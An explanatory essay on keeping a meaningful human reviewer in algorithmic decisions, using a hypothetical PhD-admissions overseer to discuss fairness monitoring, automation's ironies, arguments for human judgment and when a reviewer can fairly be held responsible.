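# Keeping a meaningful human role in algorithmic decisions

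## What does it mean to automate a human decision-maker away?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that is based on a score, ranking or recommendation from software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives two standard examples, a bank that uses such software to help decide on loans and a state that uses it to help choose which prisoners to release on parole. Organisations that use such software often appoint someone to check its outputs about individuals and act on problems. This person is the reviewer, also called an overseer or a "human in the loop". Automating the reviewer away means removing her from the decision, or keeping her in it with no real influence on the outcome.

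The phrase comes from an article by Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers at German institutions. Much of the article is about diesel emissions cheating. A journal published it in 2024 as *Software doping analysis for human oversight*. "Software doping" means hiding functions in a program that work against its user. The group adapted its existing method for detecting such functions to software that evaluates people.

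Their example is a large university that scores applicants to its PhD programme in computer science. A program computes each score from three things: the last university's place in an official ranking for the subject, the applicant's most recent grade point average, and a standardised test result. The score estimates how successful the applicant would be as a student. An employee named Unica oversees the individual results. She must reject everyone who scores below a set threshold unless she finds a fault in the scoring, and the university wants her to watch for unfairness in particular. The case is hypothetical but based on GRADE, a real program for PhD admissions that the University of Texas decided in 2020 to stop using.

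In an example from Biewer and colleagues, 4,096 people apply. If Unica spent five minutes on each file, the round would take her about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Five minutes is also little time to judge whether a score is fair when she cannot see how the program arrived at it. Biewer and colleagues call checking scores without help tedious, complicated and error-prone. It also slows down a process that the university automated to handle large numbers of applicants.

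The university could automate Unica away by abolishing her post and letting the program reject everyone below the threshold by itself. It could also do so while keeping her and her job description. She would have thousands of scores to review and no way to tell a sound one from a faulty one, so she would confirm them one after another. Biewer and colleagues call somebody in that position a "button-pusher". Her role would be nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but she lacks the power, the knowledge or the time to change an outcome. Applicants below the threshold would get the same rejection under either arrangement, except that the letter would have a person's name at the bottom if Unica stayed.

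### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a distinction that helps explain how somebody can take part in every decision and make no difference to any of them. (Kevin Baum also co-wrote the Unica example; Johann Laux works at the Oxford Internet Institute.) They sort human roles by what would happen without the person. A gate is a person who must act before any decision takes effect. A switch is a person who can stop or change a decision that otherwise goes through. When a gate is off sick for a week, rejections pile up on her desk, whereas the letters still go out when a switch is away.

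Engineers had long placed approving and vetoing a computer's decision on a single scale. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a well-known ten-level version that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's work in 1978. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it does so unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more step up in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because the human's silence blocks the decision at level five and lets it through at level six.

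A person whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, because the output cannot take effect without their endorsement. This is true even if they sign four hundred forms in an afternoon without reading them, since the definition depends only on whether the endorsement is causally necessary, not on how much thought goes into it.

Requiring a person's signature before a decision takes effect does not guarantee that the person influences what is decided. As Baum and Laux point out, somebody who clicks "approve" every time without real judgement does not become an overseer by doing so. A formal right of veto can be just as ineffective if the employee who holds it has no idea which decisions deserve a veto, or has only ninety seconds for each batch.

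On the other hand, a reviewer who never overrides the software's output may still be exercising oversight. If she was watching and would have stopped a defective decision, then by not intervening she certifies the decisions she lets pass. Baum and Laux count this kind of watching as a large part of effective oversight. So the number of overrides cannot settle whether her role is nominal, because that depends on what she would have done if the output had been wrong.

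Unica seems to be both a gate and a switch. She is a gate for applicants below the threshold, who are out only once she rejects them. Those above it move on to the next stage unless she pulls them out, which makes her a switch for them. In the worked example, she turns down a man with an average score after looking at his file. Baum and Laux allow for such mixtures. Their example is a self-driving car that needs the driver's consent to change lanes but picks its route without asking. Unica could therefore lose her influence over low-scoring applicants by rejecting them all, or over high-scoring ones by never looking at them.

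### What Unica is looking for

"Unfair" covers several complaints that one can make about a scoring program, and Biewer and colleagues keep them apart.

Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly. Suppose two applicants have the same grades and test result, and their universities rank 40th and 41st. If a program scores one of them 70 and the other 45, it violates individual fairness. Somebody has to decide what counts as similar and how far apart two scores may be, and the authors think no single answer fits every context.

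Group fairness requires that some statistic, such as the acceptance rate or the error rate, be suitably equal across groups. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and 50 women and 100 men pass the threshold. The acceptance rates are 10 and 20 per cent, so by this measure the program is unfair to women. It might still treat every pair of similar applicants alike, for instance if fewer of the women came from highly ranked universities. Conversely, a program that passed 20 per cent of each group but chose the women at random would equalise the rates and still treat individual women unfairly.

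The authors define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without a justifying reason. They note that EU case law contains the same definition. A university discriminates if it rejects a 45-year-old because of her age and admits a 25-year-old with a matching application. It can also discriminate by giving a blind applicant the same printed test as everyone else, because that treats different cases alike.

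The words "without a justifying reason" matter because software can establish that two similar applicants have received different scores, but Biewer and colleagues believe that judging whether there is a good reason for the difference largely resists formalisation. They therefore take unfairness in the scores as a sign of possible discrimination, and think it unworkable to let a tool rule out unfair treatment without a human overseer. An unfair score also does not always lead to an unfair decision. In one of their examples, software wrongly marks down an applicant with an excellent CV because of age, but the employer fairly rejects the same person, who is known to have forged a diploma, for that reason.

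The help proposed for Unica addresses only individual unfairness that the scoring program itself introduces. It does not address disparities between groups, or unfairness that comes from unequal schooling before anyone applies, from poor input data, or from a reviewer who misreads a score or is prejudiced.

### The argument for keeping her

The remark about automating Unica away closes a short philosophical assessment of the proposal. Step by step, the reasoning runs like this:

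1. A person is morally responsible for a decision only if she has epistemic access to its consequences, that is, enough well-justified beliefs about what will result from it.
2. Unica has no insight into the fairness of the scoring program. She cannot justifiably believe even that her decisions add no further unfairness to the world, so others usually cannot properly hold her responsible for them.
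3. A fairness monitor, which is software that checks another system's outputs for unfair treatment while that system is in use, gives her some of the insight she lacks.
4. With its help, one can realistically expect her to detect some cases of apparent unfairness and also to resolve them competently, although she may need additional information.
5. In this respect, she should not be "automated away".

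The last step refers to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and no one can properly answer for it because no one could sufficiently control or foresee what the machine did.

The claims in steps 3 and 4 about what the monitor would do for Unica are expectations. Biewer and colleagues presented the monitor using what they call a toy example, did not claim it was ready for real cases, and were still planning studies in which people would make hiring decisions with and without it.

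A larger difficulty is that the argument lacks a premise between steps 4 and 5. Unica's ability to resolve an unfair score does not show that she, or any other person, should do so. She could also calculate the applicants' grade averages by hand, but nobody would conclude that the university should take that task away from the computer. Step 5 needs a further premise, perhaps that software would resolve these cases worse than she does, or that the university owes a rejected applicant a human judgement. The article claims that weighing justifying reasons is mostly beyond formal methods, and that various parties have a legitimate interest in ascribing responsibility to human deciders. Either point could help supply the premise, but the article does not explain how either leads to the conclusion.

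Their wording also permits a more modest reading. "Should not" can express an expectation, as in "the train should not be late." The sentence is then a prediction that a Unica who has a monitor will not end up as a button-pusher, and steps 1 to 4 partly support it without an extra premise. But on this reading, the argument gives the university no reason not to abolish her post. On both readings, "in this respect" limits the conclusion to resolving unfair scores and leaves open who should do the scoring.

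### The tasks that are left over

Jobs like Unica's are not new. The university automated the scoring, which software could do, and left her to deal with the faults. Inagaki, following a 1991 classification by Rouse, describes three traditional ways of dividing work between people and machines. A designer can give each function to whichever performs it better, or can decide by cost and employ a person wherever automation would be more expensive. In the third, leftover allocation, the designer automates everything that technology allows and gives people the rest. Inagaki objects that dividing work by cost or by leftovers ignores what human beings are like. Operators may not be able to tell which functions they are responsible for.

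The work left to people also changes as automation proceeds. An author in Communications of the ACM, who used to recommend automating the easy parts first, writes that people who once did a mixture of simple and complex work find that more and more of it is complex.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why the work automation leaves to people is hard to do well. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where an operator monitors an automatic system and takes over when it fails. She argued that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting them. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Operators learn about a process by running it and seeing what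 happens, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for some time may have become an inexperienced one. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have the chance to learn.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited 1950 vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She called monitoring very boring but very responsible, and knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

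Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A firm installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. When rules fully specify a decision, a computer can apply them faster, and to more factors, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the firm brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far it can rely on the operator's judgement of the result. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

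Not all of this applies to an admissions office. Unica needs no manual dexterity, and a file can usually wait until tomorrow, unlike a failing reactor. She also avoids the impossible task to the extent that she judges something the program does not compute, such as whether a difference in scores is justified. But she gets less feedback than the plant operator. He sees the output swing when he misjudges an adjustment, whereas she never learns how an applicant she rejected would have done, so she has little chance to get better at telling good scores from bad.

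The cases that call for Unica's attention may also be rare; in the worked example, the monitor flags three of the 4,096 applicants. Bainbridge held that an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely abnormalities, and a fairness monitor is such an alarm. She then asked who would notice if the alarm was not working properly. Unica's monitor raises the same question even when it works as designed, since it can run out of time before it finds unfairness that exists. Biewer and colleagues warn that a reviewer could take the absence of an alert as proof that the applicant's score is fair.

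## Why keep a person in a decision that software could make?

Unica can resolve some unfair scores once a monitor has pointed them out, but this does not explain why a person should do the work rather than a second program. The usual reason is that people catch mistakes that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find this plausible for now but expect it to become less convincing as the technology improves. If accuracy were the only reason to have a reviewer, the university should replace her once a program becomes more accurate than she is.

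Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have given at least four other reasons. How often a person would need to step in depends on the reason, and ranges from every decision to the occasional complaint.

### Facts that no form asked for

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told the story, and Huq (2020) repeats it in *A Right to a Human Decision* as perhaps the most powerful illustration of a worry he then argues against.

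Many arguments for human judgment rest on what Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls individual justice, the ideal that a decision-maker must assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal. A program that learned to score applicants from the records of earlier students seems to fail it by design, because it works by generalising from earlier cases. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts predictive algorithms, whose authority comes from patterns in whole populations, with legal judgments, whose credibility has traditionally come from careful evaluation of the individual.

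An example from war shows what a person might add. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) discusses a targeting system that correctly identifies an enemy soldier as a lawful target while he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. He is still a combatant, but a person might hesitate to kill him, and Wood and Rebera argue that nobody could train a system on every factor of this kind. They add that people can notice something that matters when they were not looking for it. Similarly, an admissions file could contain a letter explaining that an applicant's grades fell in the year she nursed her father. Unica's program does not read letters, so the letter would not affect her score.

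A reviewer with the discretion to consider the letter may also be influenced by the applicant's surname. Huq's main evidence for this risk comes from criminal sentencing in the United States. Federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. One analysis he cites found that being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq doubts the more favorable explanation that judges were now fitting sentences to facts the guidelines had left out.

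This record is strong evidence against giving officials open-ended discretion over every case. It is weaker evidence against letting a reviewer depart from the software only where she finds a fault, particularly if the university makes her write down the fault. Solove and Matsumi (2024) also see a problem with automating decisions to remove human bias. Automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and exclude the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. By that reasoning, a university that replaces a prejudiced admissions officer with a score gets the answer to a narrower question, not her judgment without the prejudice. But Solove and Matsumi also say that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output.

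Huq also doubts that judging people on population-wide evidence is wrong in general. States do it when they require seat belts, and human officials generalise too. He does see one difference that can matter, and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she can see it. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Huq thinks evidence like the owner's is good enough for predictions but worse for holding people responsible for what they did, because a penalty that does not depend on a person's conduct gives nobody a reason to behave better. On this view, such evidence is acceptable for Unica's program, which predicts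 how applicants will do as students, but not for a program that accuses applicants of plagiarism because cheating was common at their old university.

None of this helps Catherine Taylor, who complained that the check had got her wrong. Huq therefore considers a narrower arrangement, in which only people who lose can ask for human review, and perhaps only those who just missed the threshold. He still objects, because undeserving people will appeal as well (he calls them the Elizabeth Taylors), and an official can't easily tell them from the Catherines. Who appeals may depend more on wealth, education or social class than on the merits of the case. Each wrongful reversal gives an undeserving person a benefit that could have gone to someone in need. The law also often fixes in advance which facts count, in which case a new fact changes nothing. And if the data leave out something important,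 Huq would rather improve the data for everybody than correct one case at a time.

The objection about who appeals is weaker where a fairness monitor selects the cases, because an applicant then needs neither money nor confidence to get a second look. But a monitor that checks for inconsistent scores will not find the letter about the sick father, so the university still depends on applicants to raise facts of that kind. Unica's instructions also let her act on a new fact that reveals a faulty score. The university can collect better data and still correct this year's mistakes. Huq himself acknowledges that individual cases might help to diagnose faults in the system.

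### Somebody to answer for it

Rejected applicants may want to know why, and may want somebody to blame if the reason is bad. Wood and Rebera argue that a machine can take over the tasks in a person's job but never the responsibility that goes with them. An organisation can redistribute that responsibility among people but cannot get rid of it.

That does not mean any of it must go to a reviewer. The university chose the program and set the threshold, and it can reopen a case or pay compensation, which Unica cannot do. Huq answers the common complaint that machines give no reasons by arguing that designers supplied the reasons earlier, when they chose the training data and decided what the program should predict. He suggests that reasons fixed in code may be harder to manipulate afterwards than the reasons behind a court's judgment. He adds that public bodies often act without giving reasons,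 as the US Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case, or a trial judge does when overruling an objection to evidence.

A designer's reasons can explain why the program gives weight to test results, but not why this applicant scored 45 when a nearly identical one would have scored 70, if the designers never noticed that the program does this. The university can then tell the applicant only that the program ran as usual. To say more, it needs somebody who can look into the case, understand what happened and change the result. The law professor Frederick Schauer, whom Huq quotes, describes giving reasons as a way of opening a conversation, and that conversation needs someone who can reply to the applicant.

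That person could do all this after the decision, when the applicant asks, without taking part in the other four thousand. Blame may belong higher up, with whoever bought the program or ignored complaints about it. Putting the reviewer's name on the rejection letter even risks giving the university somebody else to blame. That would be unfair if she had no insight into the scoring, for the reason Biewer and colleagues gave. So answerability is a good reason to have a named person with real authority, but a weak reason to have Unica sign every letter.

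### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should themselves be exposed to decisions of that kind. This defence of human judgment, which they call role-reversibility, does not depend on people being more accurate than software. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be the defendant, and that possibility gives judging a sense of "there but for the grace of god". By the same reasoning, they say courts will be ready for robot jurors when there are robot defendants. They think role-reversibility explains some core features of the jury trial and is among the best reasons to preserve it, though they do not claim that jury trials came about for this reason.

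Role-reversibility is harder to apply to an admissions office. Unica may once have applied to universities, but an administrator in her fifties is unlikely to compete for a PhD place again, and universities don't pick admissions staff by lot from the applicants. The idea fits best where everyone is subject to the same power, as with the criminal law.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democratic government needs role-reversibility while judges are human. But role-reversibility serves other ends, and AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For instance, if we want judges to be liable to judgment so that they will not be careless or cruel, a system that is neither would not need that safeguard.

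In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) restated their case by connecting it to mercy. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Huq had already rejected mercy as a basis for a right to a human decision, on the ground that nobody is entitled to it. But a defendant who has no right to mercy may still have a claim to a judge who is capable of it, much as an applicant for a discretionary grant can fairly expect somebody to consider the application. The claim about automation is the weaker part of the 2023 argument. Software can reduce a penalty when it detects signs of remorse, but whether that counts as mercy depends on whether mercy requires the judge to feel something, and people may disagree about that.

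Huq also disputes the broader idea that a human decision shows more respect. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank people quickly and summarily. People there have to let a powerful stranger, who may simply dislike them, examine their failings. Some would rather deal with a machine that does not judge them in that way. Defenders of human decisions have to reply that respect depends on how the official behaves. That is true, but it means that having an official is not enough to secure respect.

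Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. People could go to court if the tool was poorly made, and its design would have to account for due process, privacy and discrimination. In an essay for Psyche, he explains that this right is more a claim to be assessed with a good tool than a claim to a correct decision. Any review should therefore look at how the tool performs overall as well as at single cases. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

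On this view, the misclassification of Catherine Taylor does not by itself show that anybody wronged her. That depends on whether the system that classified her was flawed. Huq compares criminal trials, where the standard of reasonable doubt means that we tolerate some wrongful convictions. The comparison works for undiscovered errors. Courts accept that some unknown number of prisoners are innocent, but they do not tell a prisoner whose innocence has come to light that the error rate was acceptable. An unfair score that a monitor has detected is more like that prisoner's conviction. Huq's proposal gives the university good reason to test and improve its program, but no good reason to leave a known mistake uncorrected, so somebody or something has to correct it.

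### Whether a difference is justified

That could still be a program. For example, it might give an applicant the better of the two scores whenever the monitor finds a suspicious difference. But some differences are deserved. Biewer and colleagues doubt that weighing the reasons for a difference can be formalised, and they conclude that effective human oversight is essential.

The two applicants described earlier differ only by one place in the university ranking but get very different scores. There may be a reason for the gap, such as the lower-ranked university no longer requiring a thesis, or it may be an accident of the data the program learned from. A rule about theses could cover this case, but the next might depend on a change in grading, a wartime closure or a ranking that puts small departments at a disadvantage. Even when all the facts are known, somebody has to decide how much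 a missing thesis should count against an applicant who had no say in whether one was required.

Huq, the critic of human decisions, agrees with much of this. He limits his case for machines to decisions that are made in large numbers and have enough past records to support good predictions. He thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, at least "until it is possible to settle morals by machine". His examples of suitable tasks include hiring and welfare decisions, so he must think their predictive part can be separated from their moral part. Unica's job is divided roughly that way. The program predicts who will succeed, and she decides whether a suspicious difference is justified. Huq's limits would therefore leave a good part of her work to a person.

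The range of decisions fit for software may grow. In 2020, Huq expected tools that learn to predict one specified outcome to remain unfit for ethical decisions for the foreseeable future. Today's language models can read an entire application, including letters, and argue for and against treating two applicants differently. Progress was already visible in 2023, when a version of ChatGPT passed the American bar exam at the 90th percentile, according to Notice & Comment.

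Wood and Rebera argue that machines will not catch up with humans because human sensitivity to a situation cannot be written down as rules. If it could, they say, engineers would probably have built it into machines already. But a machine may still be able to learn a skill that cannot be put into rules. As Wood and Rebera explain in the same paper, no engineer writes down the rules by which a large machine-learning system works. The system forms its own model of patterns in the data, which is why they call it opaque. The same objection applies to the claim that justifying reasons resist formalisation.

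A better reply is that it would be hard to know whether the software had become good at this. The university can check a prediction by waiting to see who graduates, but no later event shows whether a difference in treatment was justified. Huq says that machine decisions are inappropriate where there is no sound measure of the desired result, and moral judgments look like a clear case. Still, one could compare the software with careful reviewers. If it agreed with them as often as they agreed with each other, it would be hard to insist that only people can make these judgments.

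The argument would then have to be about authority. Reasonable people disagree about how much hardship should excuse a poor grade, and a university may want the decision made by someone who can answer for it. That position is respectable, but it draws on the argument about answerability and no longer relies on software being bad at moral judgment.

### What people think of having a person involved

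People affected by a decision tend to want a human involved in making it. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held five three-hour workshops in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, with a total of 60 participants. Participants discussed imaginary cases of stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring and law enforcement. They saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but rigid, and largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They also valued being able to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system, which the researchers call negotiability.

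Most studies that compare a human decision-maker with a fully automated one find that people consider the human fairer. For Unica, the relevant comparison is between software alone and software plus a person, and those results are mixed. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier studies found no significant difference when a person supervised the software. A third found that combining the two could make a procedure seem more just, but for complex tasks this held only when participants saw the alternatives side by side.

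Yurrita and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, ran a larger test, using a system that the municipality of Amsterdam had suggested for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let out property to holidaymakers about what mattered to them in whoever makes the decision. Three things stood out: whether a person was involved, what type of model the software used, and where its data came from.

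A preregistered online experiment with 223 participants varied three features of a municipality's search for illegal rentals. The municipality used either software alone or software and a person together, the software either followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, and its data were either public or not. Participants read about the search, then rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the fairness of the process.

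Involving a person raised ratings of the decision-maker's ability and benevolence, and an exploratory analysis suggested that it raised integrity ratings too. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own on perceived integrity. Participants who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also considered the process fairer. Further analysis suggested that involving a person made the process seem fairer because participants saw the decision-maker as more capable and more honest.

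These findings are about impressions, since participants judged a description without learning whether the person had corrected any mistakes. A municipality could get the same ratings by appointing an official who approves everything, as long as the public did not find out. Perceived fairness can also depend on things unrelated to how well the process works. In another exploratory analysis, participants who agreed with the rental policy tended to see more integrity in the decision-maker, and through that more fairness in the process.

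People can also reject an algorithm that works. Huq recounts that Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city abandoned the tool in 2018 and returned to human decision-making, after which it found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Impressions still matter to an institution that needs people to accept its decisions. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people comply more with the law after an official has given them a hearing, although Huq notes that others have challenged the evidence. The preference for a human decision-maker may also fade. Huq thinks that what strikes us as dehumanising may seem sensible and mundane to our children. A university that kept a reviewer only because applicants like the idea would have no reason to give her real influence, and would lose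 its reason for keeping her if applicants' preferences changed.

### How much of a person each reason calls for

Role-reversibility is the only reason that requires a person in every case. If a judge should be somebody who could also be a defendant, then a conviction by software falls short of the ideal, even if the defendant can appeal to a human judge. A human signature on the software's decision would not be enough either, because a person who signs without judging has no occasion to think "there but for the grace of god". But this reason applies mainly to courts and similar institutions, and hardly at all to a PhD programme.

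Individual justice is often better served by giving applicants access to a person who can change the result than by having somebody read every file. The facts that nobody anticipated are often ones that only the applicant knows, and a reviewer who sees the same three numbers as the program will not discover them. Answerability calls for much the same arrangement. Confident and well-off people are more likely to appeal, so it would help if the university also had somebody read a random sample of files from applicants who don't.

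The argument from moral trade-offs applies when the software, a monitor or a complaint has raised the question of whether a difference is justified. For Unica, that means a handful of files. Wood and Rebera give a practical reason not to spread her attention much further. They describe judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up and rest restores. They have military commanders in mind, but a reviewer who has spent the week confirming routine rejections will also have less judgment left for a difficult file on Friday afternoon.

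Better software would weaken some of these reasons more than others. The argument from accuracy would be the first to fail. The argument from unanticipated facts would weaken as programs became able to process letters and explanations, though not for those who agree with Binns that only human judgment can do justice to an individual. The claim that software cannot weigh justifications would also weaken. The arguments from answerability and role-reversibility would remain, because even a program that never made a mistake could not take the blame or stand trial.

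For Unica's university, the missing premise could then be that it is a moral question whether a flagged difference in scores is justified, and that a person who can answer to the applicant should decide it. With this premise, the argument supports giving her the flagged cases and the appeals, but it does not require her to sign the other rejections.

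## When can a reviewer fairly be held responsible?

Suppose the university gives Unica one forty-hour week to check all 4,096 scores for unfairness. At five minutes a file, she can check 480. An applicant then complains about an unfair score, and his file is one of the 3,616 she never opened. She can answer that nobody could have checked them all in a week.

Her answer relies on the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. It means that a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. Unica therefore had no duty to check every file, whatever is in her job description. But she could have opened any single file, including this one, so the applicant may fairly ask how she chose her 480. She has a good answer if she took the rejections closest to the threshold, but not if she went home on Wednesday.

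The principle looks less secure when somebody knowingly accepts an impossible job. Imagine that Unica knew a week was too short, but assured the university it was enough because she wanted the post. She still could not check every file, but few people would accept this as a full excuse. Her promise seems to have given her a duty to do something she cannot do.

A defender of the principle can reply that Unica did wrong earlier, when she gave the assurance. At that point she could have refused the job or said that it needed nearly nine weeks. We likewise blame a drunk driver even if he could not have braked in time, because he could have left the car at home. Unica is answerable for the false assurance and its foreseeable results, including the unopened files. She may also owe something for breaking her promise, as a builder who cannot finish by June may owe compensation for the delay. Holding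 her responsible in these ways does not require a duty to do the impossible.

The reply also limits what an employer gains from her signature. If the university knew that the week was too short, it could have planned a longer one, and her agreement did not give her enough time to do the checking, so she would at most share the blame.

The university can fix a mismatch between a reviewer's duty and her ability in three ways. It can raise her ability by giving her more time, training or a fairness monitor. It can reduce the duty, for instance to the cases that a monitor flags and a random sample of the rest. Or it can move the duty to others, such as the developers, who can test the program before anyone applies. Reducing the duty is cheap and makes the job fair to Unica, but it does nothing for an applicant whose file nobody is now assigned to review.

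Moving a duty to someone else helps only if they can fulfil it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines a doubtful case in the European Union's AI Act. The provider, who develops a system, must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. But psychological research suggests that the bias also depends on motivation and on how the work is organised. The organisation using the system controls these conditions, and the provider can do little about, for example, the workload in a customer's admissions office.

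### When nobody had enough control

Sometimes there may be nobody else who could take on the duty. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such cases. He started from the premise that responsibility requires control, which means that a person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control, because it describes what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This applies even to a candle, whose manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with a candle that works normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

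Matthias imagined a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take twenty minutes to travel from Earth, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible, and no one else was responsible either. Society accepts such accidents and spreads their cost, for example through taxes and insurance.

In the next version, the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which kinds of ground are easy to cross. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias thought society must either face this responsibility gap or do without such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

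In a footnote, Matthias rejects the idea of closing the responsibility gap by adding a human checker to a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. The program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. The university is in a similar position, since it automated the scoring to deal with too many applicants. But Matthias assumes that checking takes as much expert time as doing the work. It takes less if a monitor picks out three files for review, although Unica then has much less basis for answering for the other 4,093.

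The responsibility gap is also smaller in admissions than in the Mars case. If the scoring program does not change during the round, the university can test it beforehand on as many invented applicants as it likes. Anyone who could have done this and did not may be to blame. Unica's lack of control shows only that she herself is not responsible. Matthias conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without properly warning of its dangers. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

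Compensation is a separate matter, because a law can make an organisation pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. A rejected applicant could therefore have a claim against the university even if no employee deserved blame. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) discusses both liability and moral responsibility in light of how far anyone can predict or explain what a learning robot does.

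### No grounds to disagree, and the blame anyway

The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven described a predicament for users of expert systems, which are programs that give advice in a specialised field. A user who cannot follow the system's reasoning, and has nothing else to go on, cannot reasonably disagree with it, even if she has full authority to reject its advice. If she rejected the advice and turned out to be wrong, she would have no defence.

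Suppose 95 of every 100 scores are sound and Unica sees only the scores. Any score she overturns has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, so she would usually replace a good result with a bad one. Her best policy is to approve all 100, including the five faulty ones. It would be unfair to blame her for approving those five, because she had no reason to pick them out.

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) discusses a similar employee, who works in human resources and uses software that rates applicants from scanned CVs. The paper argues that real workplaces rarely fit the idealised picture in which a person who delegates a task to a machine keeps full responsibility for what it does. People may accept a machine's output because of outside pressure or because they do not understand how it reaches its decisions, and the paper counts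 both cases as a lack of meaningful control.

Such an employee can still tell her employer that she has no way of judging the scores. If she keeps quiet for three years, she is partly responsible for the arrangement, much like the person who knowingly accepted an impossible job. But she is not responsible in the same way for each faulty score.

Organisations do not always assign responsibility fairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone gives way in a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the person nearest to the failure similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

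Unica could easily be blamed for the program's faults because her name is on the rejection letters. If a newspaper reported that the program marked down graduates of certain universities, her university could say that a trained employee had reviewed every result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, observe that designers often keep people in a system to deal with unexpected events that those people may be unable to handle. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties that come with a post, from causal responsibility, what the person actually contributed to the outcome. In a moral crumple zone, others infer a person's causal responsibility from her role.

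### Four conditions

We can't tell a scapegoat from a negligent reviewer without knowing what the person could have done. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on the Unica example, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risks. They propose that a person is effective at it if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

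Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the reviewer can disregard its output and report problems to the provider. Unica can refuse to reject an applicant with a low score, and can reject one with a high score. But if her supervisor routinely restores the program's result, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that seems to influence the system but makes no relevant difference. Requiring a two-page form for every correction would make correcting the program less attractive, but she would still have a real option to do it.

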